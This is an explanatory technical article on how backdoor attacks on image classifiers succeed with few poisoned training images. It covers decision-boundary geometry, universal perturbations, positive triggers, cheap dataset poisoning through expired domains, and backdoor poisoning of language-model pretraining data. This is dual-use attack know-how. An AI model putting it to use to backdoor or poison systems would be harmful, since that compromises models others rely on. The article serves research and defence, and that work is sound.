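# How class decision boundaries can be exploited to make image-classifier backdoors work with few poisoned samples

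## How a backdoor gets into an image classifier, and why the number of poisoned images matters

An image classifier assigns each image one label from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or stop sign. It learns to do this from a training set of labelled images, often collected from the web, so anyone who can add images to that set can influence what it learns. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters some training images so that the trained classifier handles ordinary images normally but assigns a label the attacker has chosen, called the target class, to any image containing a certain pattern, called the trigger. A trigger can be a coloured patch in a corner, a faint second image blended over the first, or a slight warping of the whole image.

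Researchers have studied these attacks since 2017, mostly on public benchmark datasets. Many experiments altered at least 1% of the training images, which is at least 500 in a set of 50,000. Some recent attacks have reportedly succeeded with five. This is surprising because the other 49,995 images are correct examples and should outweigh the five poisoned ones. Some researchers attribute it to the geometry of the classifier, because at some places along the boundaries between classes, a small change can move an image across the boundary or move the boundary past the image.

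### Scores, margins and boundaries

Most modern classifiers work in two stages. A deep network $F$, the feature extractor, turns an image $x$ into a vector of numbers $z = F(x)$. A final linear layer then gives each class $c$ a score,

$$s_c(z) = \langle w_c, z \rangle + b_c,$$

which means that it multiplies each entry of $z$ by a weight for that class, adds the results and adds a constant. The class with the highest score wins. The space of all vectors $z$ is the feature space. In ResNet-18, a common network in this research, it has 512 dimensions, but two are enough to show how things work.

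In a toy network, the cat score is the first entry of $z$ and the dog score is the second. For one photograph of a cat, the extractor computes $z = (2.5, 1.5)$, so the network predicts "cat". The margin of a class is its score minus the highest score among the other classes. The cat's margin is 1, and it would still be 1 if a third class, "truck", scored 0.2. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two leading classes tie, which here is the line $z_1 = z_2$. If cat photographs average $(3, 1)$ and dog photographs average $(1, 3)$, these mean vectors are the class prototypes, and the boundary runs exactly halfway between them. In a real network the boundary may not be halfway, because training chooses the weights to reduce errors on individual images.

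An attacker who wants the classifier to call this cat a dog can change either the picture or the classifier. Changing the picture can shift its features by $(-0.6, +0.6)$ to $(1.9, 2.1)$, which is on the dog side. The changed picture is called an adversarial example, and it exploits a flaw that a normally trained network already has. A universal perturbation is a single change of this kind that works on many images. A backdoor changes the classifier, which gives the attacker much more freedom in choosing the pattern.

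An attack can also combine the two methods. A pattern that shifts features by only $(-0.4, +0.4)$ leaves the cat at $(2.1, 1.9)$, where it is still classified as a cat but with a margin of just 0.2. A small change to the weights during training is then enough to change the predicted class. Most attacks that work with few poisoned images use some version of this combination.

### Poisoning the training set

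The basic recipe comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. The attacker picks some training images at random, puts the trigger on a copy of each, labels the copies with the target class and adds them to the training set. Training then proceeds as usual. It adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make a total penalty as small as possible, and with $n$ clean images and $m$ poisoned ones that total is

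$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(f_\theta(\hat{x}_j), \hat{y}_j),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the whole classifier and $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. Nothing in the procedure treats the second sum differently from the first. The network can lower the second sum by learning that the trigger means "target class", and since clean images don't contain the trigger, this costs it almost nothing in the first. Afterwards the attacker puts the trigger on a new image, and the classifier returns the target class.

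Gu and colleagues found that their digit recogniser had developed filters in its first layer that responded to the trigger. In their traffic-sign network, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

When $m$ is several thousand, it is easy to see why training would produce such a detector. With $m = 5$ and $n = 50{,}000$, the second sum has one term for every 10,000 in the first, and the recipe alone no longer explains the result.

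### What the attacker controls and knows

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks, separates attackers who can only alter training data from those who also control the training process. The number of poisoned images matters mainly for the first group, because attackers who control training can plant a backdoor by other means. BadNets is harder to classify. Gu and colleagues imagined a dishonest company that trains networks for customers, and in some runs they changed the training settings to make the attack work. Later researchers, including Wu and colleagues, treat it as a pure data-poisoning attack.

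Even an attacker who can only alter data may know a lot or very little about the victim. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, whose attack needs some of the lowest counts in the literature, distinguish three cases:

- **White-box:** the attacker knows the network's architecture and has data from the same distribution.
- **Gray-box:** the attacker has similar data and can guess the family of network, but not the exact one.
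- **Black-box:** the attacker knows neither model nor data and has to rely on public substitutes.

In each case the attacker designs the trigger on a surrogate model, a network of their own that they can experiment on in place of the victim's. The attacker hopes that a pattern that moves features in the surrogate will also move them in the victim's network. A plain patch doesn't require a surrogate.

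These labels are not used consistently. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, use "gray-box" for an attacker who can alter part of the training data but knows nothing about the victim's model. Feng and colleagues define black-box attackers as knowing neither the model nor the data, but in describing their experiments they mention only a mismatch of architectures.

Attacks also differ in whether they change labels. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned images have false labels. For example, a picture of a cat with the trigger added might be labeled "dog". The rest of the picture indicates a cat, so training strongly pushes the network to use the trigger to predict "dog". In a clean-label attack, every image keeps its true label. The attacker usually adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class, such as dogs, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.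 However, the network learns the trigger less strongly because it can predict "dog" from the dog itself.

### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary test images, and a noticeable drop in it reveals the attack. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) notes that most attacks aim for a success rate above 95%, though Feng and colleagues use 90% as their threshold. Papers also disagree on whether to count test images that already belong to the target class. If these images are counted, a trigger that does nothing would still score about 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. This matters little for an attack with a success rate near 100%, but it can make a failed attack appear to work slightly.

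The poison rate is the share of training images that are poisoned. Three common benchmarks in this field are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training images, and TinyImageNet, which has 100,000.

| Poison rate | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 images | 10,000 images |
| 1% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 100 |
| 0.05% | 25 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 10 |

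The same poisoning rate can cover a different share of the target class in different datasets. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, while CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have 500. Five images are therefore 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 class but 1% of a CIFAR-100 class. A clean-label attack that alters only target-class images can poison at most 1% of the whole CIFAR-100 training set, even if it alters every image in that class.

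### The first attacks

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and used a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tested the single pixel on all 90 pairs of true digit and target digit. The backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up "only 10%" of the training set, a share considered low in 2017. On US traffic signs, yellow squares and other stickers made the network label more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

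A few months later Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced the attack now known as Blended. It mixes a pattern $k$ into the whole image,

$$x' = \alpha k + (1 - \alpha)x,$$

with a small $\alpha$ in the training images, to keep the pattern faint, and often a larger one at test time. The attacker in this work knows neither the model nor the training data. The victim was a face recogniser trained on around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. With a random-noise pattern, 115 poisoned images gave a success rate of 97%, and clean accuracy stayed at 97.8%.

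An attack in 2017 already worked with 115 poisoned images in 600,000, or about 0.02%, so low poisoning rates are not new. But this rate makes the attack look stronger than it was, for two reasons. First, the attack used a stronger trigger at test time ($\alpha = 0.5$) than in training ($\alpha = 0.2$), and success fell to 54% when the strengths were equal. Second, the dataset averaged fewer than 500 images per person, so 115 poisoned images would make up around a fifth of a typical target's class, a much larger share than five images in a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000.

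Chen and colleagues reported 100% success with five poisoned images, but their trigger was a single photograph with a little noise added, so the network only had to memorise a face. It is harder to use five images to train a network to respond to a pattern that works on any picture.

On the benchmarks that Feng and colleagues use, the same two attacks appear to need far more poisoned images. In their comparison, BadNets and Blended both need a poison rate of at least 7% to pass 90% success, which would be 3,500 images on CIFAR-10. The minimum rate evidently depends on the dataset, training schedule and trigger strength as well as the attack, so comparing rates across papers can be badly misleading. Most of the field used high rates anyway. Abad and colleagues list the rates in about twenty papers, all between 0.5% and 50%.

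The trigger seems to matter at least as much as the poison rate. Abad and colleagues trained 11,120 backdoored models and found trigger size more influential than poison rate. Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a face network, keeping its feature extractor frozen, so poisoning could only move boundaries in a fixed feature space. A Hello Kitty pattern needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach 93% success, while a random pattern reached 99.9% with 11. The random pattern was also blended in more strongly, which confounds the comparison, but a hundredfold gap suggests that some patterns start out much better placed in the feature space than others.

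### Why a small number matters

A defender who inspects a random sample of the training images is unlikely to find a poisoned one if there are only a few. Someone who checks 1,000 images out of 50,000, and recognises any poisoned image on sight, is almost certain to find one if the set contains 500 but has only about a 10% chance if it contains five. Automatic detectors have a related problem when there are only a handful of poisoned images to pick out.

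The number of poisoned images an attack needs determines who can carry it out. The best evidence on attackers' access to training data comes from Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes the same arrangement for the newer DataComp CommonPool. When a domain in the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, and $1,000 would have bought at least 0.05%. On the day another dataset, COYO-700M, was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for no more than $1,000.

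The buyer controls the pictures but not the captions, yet isn't limited to clean-label attacks. They can create a mislabelled image by placing a cat picture with the trigger at an address captioned "dog". Carlini and colleagues swapped 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the data, and trained a model that matches pictures to text. In 60% of cases, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted. This attack targeted individual pictures, which is easier than creating a trigger that works on any picture. They looked for signs that anyone had used the method in a real attack and found none. Six of the ten datasets they studied have since adopted integrity checks.

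More recent work on access to training data concerns text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public comment sections as a way into the training data of language models. They detected comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 72% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Together, these rates imply that planted comments could end up in 0.13% of all documents. This figure is closer to an upper bound than a forecast because it assumes the attacker posts on every page with comments.

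A backdoor's success may depend on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in all of them, although the largest was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. If image classifiers behaved the same way, a bigger training set would offer no protection, and the 40,000 images that $60 could buy would be far more than an attacker needs. Nobody has shown that they do. Feng and colleagues poison 0.01% of each training set, so their count rises from five images on CIFAR-10 to ten on TinyImageNet, and their results don't show whether five would have been enough there.

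## What makes an image easy to push across a class boundary

An attacker with only a few poisoned images can't expect to move a class boundary far, so it matters how close images already are to one. Researchers can calculate this distance exactly for a linear classifier but have to estimate it for a deep network. They have also found that the shortest paths from different images to a boundary run in similar directions, which helps explain why a single pattern can change the predicted labels of most images in a dataset.

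### Distance to a flat boundary

In feature space, the boundary between classes $a$ and $b$ is the set of points where their scores tie:

$$\langle w_a - w_b, z \rangle + b_a - b_b = 0.$$

The left-hand side is the lead of $a$ over $b$, which equals the margin of $a$ when $b$ is its strongest rival. The shortest path from a point to a plane meets the plane at a right angle, so here it runs along the vector $w_a - w_b$. Each unit of movement against that vector lowers the lead by $\|w_a - w_b\|$, the vector's length. The lead therefore reaches zero after a distance of

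$$t = \frac{s_a(z) - s_b(z)}{\|w_a - w_b\|}.$$

In the toy network, the cat image at $(2.5, 1.5)$ scores 1 higher for "cat" than for "dog". The two classes' weight vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so their difference is $(1, -1)$, with length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The distance to the boundary is the score gap divided by this length, $1/1.41 \approx 0.71$. The step $(-0.5, +0.5)$ has that length and moves the image to the boundary at $(2, 2)$.

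The division matters because the margin alone is not a distance. Doubling every weight and constant doubles every margin but leaves all the boundaries where they were. The nearest boundary may not belong to the runner-up. Suppose the toy network also has a class "truck" with weights $(4, 4)$ and constant $-15.8$. The cat photograph gets a truck score of 0.2, so "truck" comes last, 2.3 behind "cat". The difference between the cat and truck weights is $(-3, -4)$, which has length 5, so the truck boundary is at a distance of $2.3/5 = 0.46$. This is closer than the dog boundary, so the photograph needs a smaller change to be classified as "truck" than as "dog".

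### Distance in a real network

A deep network's class scores are not linear in the pixels an attacker changes. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) handles this by replacing each score with its linear approximation at the current image, using gradients in place of the weight vectors. It then applies the distance formula to every rival class, steps to the nearest approximate boundary, and repeats from the new image until the label changes.

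For an image with a single pixel, DeepFool's steps are Newton's method for finding the zero of a function. Suppose the pixel's value is $x = 3$ and one class's score exceeds another's by $x^2 - 4$, so the true boundary is at $x = 2$. At $x = 3$ the difference is 5 and its slope is 6, so the first step moves $x$ to $3 - 5/6 \approx 2.17$. The second moves it to about 2.006. DeepFool then lengthens the total change by 2%, which moves $x$ to about 1.99, just past the boundary.

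The method is greedy and may miss the shortest route, so it gives an upper limit on the true distance. Even so, the distances were small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the length of each change by the length of the image, treating both as vectors of pixel values. The average ratio was 3% for a small network on CIFAR-10 and 0.19% for GoogLeNet on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. It was higher for handwritten digits, at 11% to 20%.

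Those networks are old, but more recent measurements suggest that training affects how far images lie from the boundary more than architecture does. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) compares a ResNet-50 with a larger wide ResNet and finds little difference in this distance. Networks trained on adversarial examples differ far more from ordinarily trained ones than the two architectures do from each other.

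Individual images also vary a great deal in how easily they can be pushed across a class boundary. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) examines a related attack, in which the attacker poisons the training data so that one particular test image gets a wrong label. The experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 aeroplane images and tried to get each one classified as each of the other nine classes. The average success rate of 79% combined very easy and very hard cases, with 59% of the 900 attacks working in every trial and 17% working in fewer than 40% of trials. These rates don't directly measure an image's distance from the boundary, because poisoning also changes the network.

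### One change for many images

DeepFool computes a separate change for each image, so these changes are no use as a trigger, which has to work on images the attacker has never seen.

In a linear classifier, the same change can push many images across a class boundary. Every cat in the two-class toy network has the same shortest direction to the dog boundary, so adding $(-1.1, +1.1)$ makes the network classify every cat with a margin below 2.2 as a dog, including the average cat at $(3, 1)$. In a deep network, the shortest direction varies from image to image, and one might expect the variations to cancel out.

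In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) used 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, to build a single change $v$ that alters the labels of many images. Their algorithm goes through the images in turn. When $v$ doesn't already change an image's label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would, adds it to $v$, and trims the result so that no pixel value changes by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. It repeats the pass until $v$ changes the labels of enough images.

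Adding the universal perturbation $v$ to 50,000 images that weren't used to build it changed the predicted labels of between 78% and 94% of them on six networks. In a separate comparison on CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with a length of at most about 4% of an average image's length changed the labels of 85% of images, while random noise of the same length changed 10%.

Later methods do better while still changing each pixel value by at most 10. Zhang, Xu and colleagues varied the network's weights slightly while computing the perturbation, so that its effect wouldn't depend on one exact set of weights (*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, 2025).

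| Network | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2016 | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% fooled | 98.4% fooled |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 92.9% |

The older algorithm may be less effective than the 2016 figures suggest. In a second comparison, also with 10,000 images, Zhang and colleagues list its fooling rate on GoogLeNet as only 55%. The gap between the two methods is wider when the attacker has little data. With 500 images, fewer than one per class, the new method fooled 88% of images on GoogLeNet and the old one fooled 16%.

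Even a high fooling rate is not enough for a backdoor attacker, because it counts any change of label, and pushing images into one chosen class is harder. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) measured how often universal perturbations did this on seven networks, excluding images that already belonged to the target class. The success rate was 71% on an ImageNet ResNet-50, 58% on GoogLeNet and 93% on a CIFAR-10 network. A trigger built from a universal perturbation can therefore work on many images before any poisoning. On CIFAR-10, where five poisoned images are reportedly enough for a backdoor, an attacker with full access to the network can push most images into the target class without poisoning any training data.

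Most attackers would have to compute the pattern on a surrogate model, and it keeps some of its effect on other models. The 2016 perturbation for VGG-19 fooled each of the five other networks on at least 53% of images. There is less evidence on vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on four of them, and these fooled five older convolutional networks on an average of 40% to 55% of images. In the opposite direction, *Vision Transformers* (2025) tests whether visible patches designed on convolutional networks stop transformers from recognising a person. Success ranged from 40% to over 99%. One transformer trained on the standard ImageNet missed 66% of people, while a counterpart trained on a larger edition missed 40%. A matching architecture therefore does not guarantee that a pattern will transfer.

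### Why the directions are shared

For each of many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the direction to the nearest point on the decision boundary. These directions lay mostly in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images had pixels. A random vector from the 100 most important dimensions fooled the classifier on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space. The boundaries around different images evidently have a lot in common, which would explain why a few images are enough to find a good perturbation. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) needed as few as 16 images to reach a fooling rate of 56%.

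Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, tried to turn this observation into a proof. They assumed flat boundaries, put every image at distance 1 from its boundary, and let the shortest directions lie in a space of $m$ dimensions. Some vector no longer than

$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta}$$

then changes the label of at least a share $1 - \delta$ of the images, if the attacker may either add or subtract it. In a linear classifier with $L$ classes the directions are differences of weight vectors, so $m = L - 1$. With ten classes and $\delta = 0.2$, the guaranteed length is about 25 times the distance to the boundary. Random noise on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, needs roughly $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times. The theorem does put universal perturbations ahead, but not by much. For deep networks $m$ is usually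 larger than the number of classes, which weakens the guarantee further, and the 2017 analysis concludes that flat boundaries can't explain the whole effect.

The second explanation is the boundary's curvature. If the region where the network keeps an image's original label is a disc of radius 5, an image one unit inside the edge can leave by moving 3 units parallel to the nearest part of the edge, because $\sqrt{5^2 - 4^2} = 3$. If the edge were straight, the image would never leave by moving parallel to it. When the boundary curves around many images in the same direction, one sideways step can move all of them across it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used only 100 training images to look for such directions in a small CIFAR-10 network. Random combinations of the most curved directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length that ordinary noise would need.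 Combinations of the shortest directions to the boundary fooled it on fewer images.

*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) relies on boundaries being largely linear and gets working perturbations from a formula, without optimisation. Despite the apparent contradiction, this is probably compatible with the curvature analysis, which also found boundaries that were nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few.

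Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) showed in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that the directions in which the decision boundary curves are associated with particular classes. In one CIFAR-10 network, adding a faint diamond pattern raises the "frog" score of almost any image, and the network classifies a deer with the pattern as a frog. Another pattern makes it classify frogs as something else. The network uses the same directions to recognise real frogs, so Jetley et al. argued that no defence could suppress these directions without reducing accuracy.

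Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, gave a similar explanation without using curvature. They compared a network's scores for an image, a universal perturbation, and the two added together. The combined scores correlated strongly with the perturbation's scores and hardly at all with the image's. They therefore interpreted the perturbation as a strong feature of the target class and the image as background noise. Their main example used one image and one target, "sea lion", but Sun and colleagues also found that the perturbation dominated the image in all seven of their networks, especially in the deeper layers.

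Whichever account is right, the attacker gets a direction that raises one class's score for nearly any picture. The difference between the accounts matters more for defence. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their networks to stop a few features from dominating, using at most 5% of the training data. Average attack success fell from 79% to 3%, and clean accuracy fell by one to four percentage points. The trade-off that Jetley and colleagues described does seem to exist, but the loss in accuracy was fairly small here.

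### Some classes are easier to enter

Although the 2016 algorithm didn't target any particular class, most of the fooled images ended up in a few classes. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its fooled images received. The arrows formed separate clusters, and nearly all the arrows in a cluster pointed to one dominant label. The researchers guessed that these dominant labels occupy large regions of image space. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) reports a stronger effect in an undefended ImageNet network, which gave nearly every perturbed image the same wrong label. Adversarially trained networks spread their errors over many more classes.

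An attacker choosing a target class benefits from knowing the chance that a small change can push an image into that class, averaged over all the classes the image might start from. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines this average and weights each starting class equally so that common classes don't distort the result.

The average can hide large differences between pairs of classes. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) finds that CIFAR-10 cats turn into dogs much more easily than into automobiles. In *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), turning one dog breed into another was easier than turning perfume into a padlock. The target class can also matter apart from its similarity to the source. *Label Universal Targeted Attack* (2019) measures how large a change is needed to move a whole class into another,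 and "school bus" stood out as an easy target even for distant classes. The proposed explanation is again that the class occupies a widely spread region.

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) gives the clearest recent figures. It computes universal perturbations on CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text, and tests them on other networks. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet, the attack moved 95% of images into "bicycle" when targeting that class, but only 15% into "road" when targeting that one. On four other networks, the rates were 85% to 96% for "bicycle" and 16% to 27% for "road". The suggested reason is that some classes depend on colours and other broad features that a faint pattern can't imitate.

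By contrast, *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) finds similar success for every target class on CIFAR-10, perhaps because ten classes leave less room for outliers than 100 or 1,000. A backdoor result for one target class on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet still might not hold for another.

### The ambiguous band

Feng and colleagues build their attack on the idea that the space between classes is nearly empty, and that a few mislabelled points there can move the boundary. They call this space the ambiguous boundary band. For two classes with prototypes $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, it contains every $z$ with

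$$\left| \left\langle z - \frac{\mu_1 + \mu_2}{2},\; \mu_1 - \mu_2 \right\rangle \right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The expression inside the bars is zero on the plane halfway between the prototypes and grows in magnitude as $z$ moves towards either one. It equals half the difference between the squared distances from $z$ to $\mu_2$ and to $\mu_1$, so the band holds the points that are almost equally far from both.

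In the toy network the prototypes are $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, the midpoint is $(2, 2)$, and $\mu_1 - \mu_2 = (2, -2)$. The original cat at $(2.5, 1.5)$ gives a value of 2. The altered cat at $(2.1, 1.9)$, which the network still classified correctly by a margin of 0.2, gives 0.4. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the altered cat is on the edge of the band and the original is well outside it.

But the band reaches $\varepsilon / \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|$ to either side of the plane, which is $0.4/2.83 \approx 0.14$ here, so $\varepsilon$ itself is not a distance. If the prototypes move ten times further apart, to $(12, -8)$ and $(-8, 12)$, the same $\varepsilon$ gives a band ten times thinner, reaching only 0.014 to either side. In a later proposition, Feng and colleagues divide the expression by $\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|$, which makes $\varepsilon$ a distance, but they keep the same name for both versions. Their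 first proposition also requires $\varepsilon$ to be much smaller than half the distance between the prototypes, which compares a squared length with a length.

More seriously, the halfway plane need not be the decision boundary. It would be the boundary for a classifier that assigned each image to the nearest prototype. A trained network's boundary depends on its learned weights, and it matches the halfway plane only if $w_1 - w_2$ points along $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ and the constant terms put the boundary midway between the prototypes. Suppose the dog score in the two-class network were $0.5z_2 + 1$ instead of $z_2$. Both prototypes would keep their labels, and $(2, 2)$ would still be a tie. But $(6, 6)$, which is on the halfway plane, would be classified as "cat", with a score of 6 against 4 for "dog".

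This matters for the theory because the proof of the first proposition assumes that the target class trails by at most $\varepsilon$ at any point in the band. At $(6, 6)$, "dog" trails by 2, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The assumption may be roughly true in practice, but Feng and colleagues don't report how closely the two planes agree in their networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) finds that changing only the decision rule can substantially affect adversarial robustness.

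The band is also unbounded because it restricts movement along only one direction. In ResNet-18's 512-dimensional feature space, the other 511 dimensions are unrestricted. In the toy network, $(100, 100)$ is in the middle of the cat–dog band but about 139 units from either prototype. A third class may also have the highest score inside the band. With "truck" included, the point $(3, 3)$ scores 3 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 8.2 for "truck". A triggered image can therefore be in the band without being near the cat–dog boundary or any clean image.

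Requiring the image to be halfway between every pair of classes at once still leaves many possible positions in feature space. With ten classes, its distance to the first prototype must equal its distance to each of the other nine. That makes nine linear equations in 512 unknowns, which generally leave a set of $512 - 9 = 503$ dimensions. For CIFAR-100, the set would have 413 dimensions. Drawings are misleading here because on a flat page, three prototypes that aren't in a line have exactly one point equally far from all of them. In the 512-dimensional feature space, two triggers could both put their images halfway between all ten classes and still put them arbitrarily far apart.

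## Triggers that already point towards the target class

When the trigger is a universal perturbation, it is already linked to the target class, so the poisoned images only have to strengthen that link.

*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorts triggers by their effect on a network trained on clean data. A positive trigger lowers the network's loss for the target label, a negative trigger raises it, and a neutral trigger barely changes the prediction. Most backdoor triggers are neutral. For example, a clean network still classifies a photo of a dog as a dog when a small checkerboard is added to the corner, so the network has to learn the whole association between the checkerboard and the target class from the poisoned images.

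### The objective

To make one positive trigger for many images, the attacker looks for a single change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{x \in S} \ell\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x + \delta),\, t\big),$$

where $f_{\text{sur}}$ is the surrogate model, $t$ is the target class and $S$ is a set of images. The bound means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The attacker starts with $\delta = 0$, calculates how the loss on a batch of images depends on each pixel of $\delta$, and takes a small step that lowers it. Any pixel that has moved further than $\varepsilon$ goes back to the limit, and the procedure repeats with another batch.

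For a linear classifier with two classes, cat and dog, we can calculate exactly which trigger $\delta$ favours dog most when each pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $a_i$ be the weight of pixel $i$ in the dog score minus its weight in the cat score. Adding $\delta$ to any image raises the dog score relative to the cat score by $\sum_i a_i \delta_i$. This gain is largest when every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $a_i$, which gives $\varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|$. If $|a_i| = a$ for all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, the gain is $3072\,\varepsilon a$. Random noise of the same strength typically changes the difference between the scores by only about $55\,\varepsilon a$, and is equally likely to raise or lower it.

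### How much work is left for the poison

Suppose the toy network has a third feature, which is zero in clean images and which neither class score uses. The average cat is then at $(3, 1, 0)$ and leads "dog" by 2. A trigger raises the third feature by $h$ and may also reduce the cat's lead directly by $r$. If training gives the third feature a weight $v$ in the dog score, the network classifies the triggered cat as a dog once

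$$v > \frac{2 - r}{h}.$$

A neutral trigger with $h = 1$ and $r = 0$ needs a weight above 2. A positive trigger that also shifts the first two features by $(-0.8, +0.8)$ has $r = 1.6$, so a weight above 0.4 is enough. A weight above 0.4 is also enough for a neutral trigger that changes the third feature five times as much. The weight doesn't affect clean images because their third feature is zero.

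However, a network learns less from an example that it already gets right. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the size of an example's gradient with respect to the class scores is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the example's label. For two classes, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the labelled class's score minus the other class's score.

In a dirty-label attack, the average cat is labelled "dog", so $g = -2$ and the push is 0.88. The positive trigger raises $g$ to $-0.4$ and lowers the push to 0.60. This helps the attacker, because the required weight falls by a factor of five and the push by only a third. In a clean-label attack, the attacker poisons dogs instead. The average dog has $g = 2$ and a push of 0.12, and the positive trigger raises $g$ to 3.6 and lowers the push to 0.03. The push falls almost as much as the required weight, so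 most of the advantage is gone.

This calculation assumes a network that has already learned the two classes. When a victim trains from scratch, every example strongly affects the network early in training, so the real penalty is probably smaller. The calculation still suggests that a clean-label attacker should also make the original picture harder to recognise.

### Making the original content harder to learn

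Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, trained a video classifier on clean data and optimised a 20-by-20-pixel patch so that the classifier assigned videos from all the other classes to the target class. They then took videos from the target class, weakened their natural features with a faint adversarial perturbation, and added the patch, keeping every video's true label. The attack limits the patch's area, to less than 1% of each frame, but not how much the patch changes the pixels. The attacker has access to the training data and knows the victim model's architecture.

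On UCF-101, a dataset of human action videos in 101 classes, poisoning 30 videos gave an attack success rate of 82%. Those videos made up 30% of the target class but only 0.3% of the whole dataset. Across ten target classes, the success rate ranged from 70% to 91%.

Most of the attack's success came from the optimised patch, which reached 61% without the extra perturbation. A fixed, unoptimised patch scored 0% with or without the perturbation. The perturbation therefore helped only when the trigger already pointed towards the target class. On a second video dataset, HMDB-51, the perturbation raised success from 69% to about 81%.

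Zhao and colleagues' success rate stayed above 60% when they poisoned between 20% and 70% of the target class, but fell to nearly zero when they poisoned all of it. They suspect this happened because the patch imitates natural features of the class, which the network hardly learns if it sees no clean examples. The faint perturbation may also contribute, since a network that sees only perturbed videos of the class could learn to recognise the perturbation, which test videos don't have.

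The paper also reports 68% success at a poison rate of 0.001%, but that poison rate can't be literally correct. If 30 videos are 0.3% of the dataset, 0.001% is a tenth of a video.

### Knowing only the target class

An attacker who contributes to a shared dataset may never see images from classes other than the target. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker has images of the target class and a public dataset for a related task that shares no classes with the victim's dataset.

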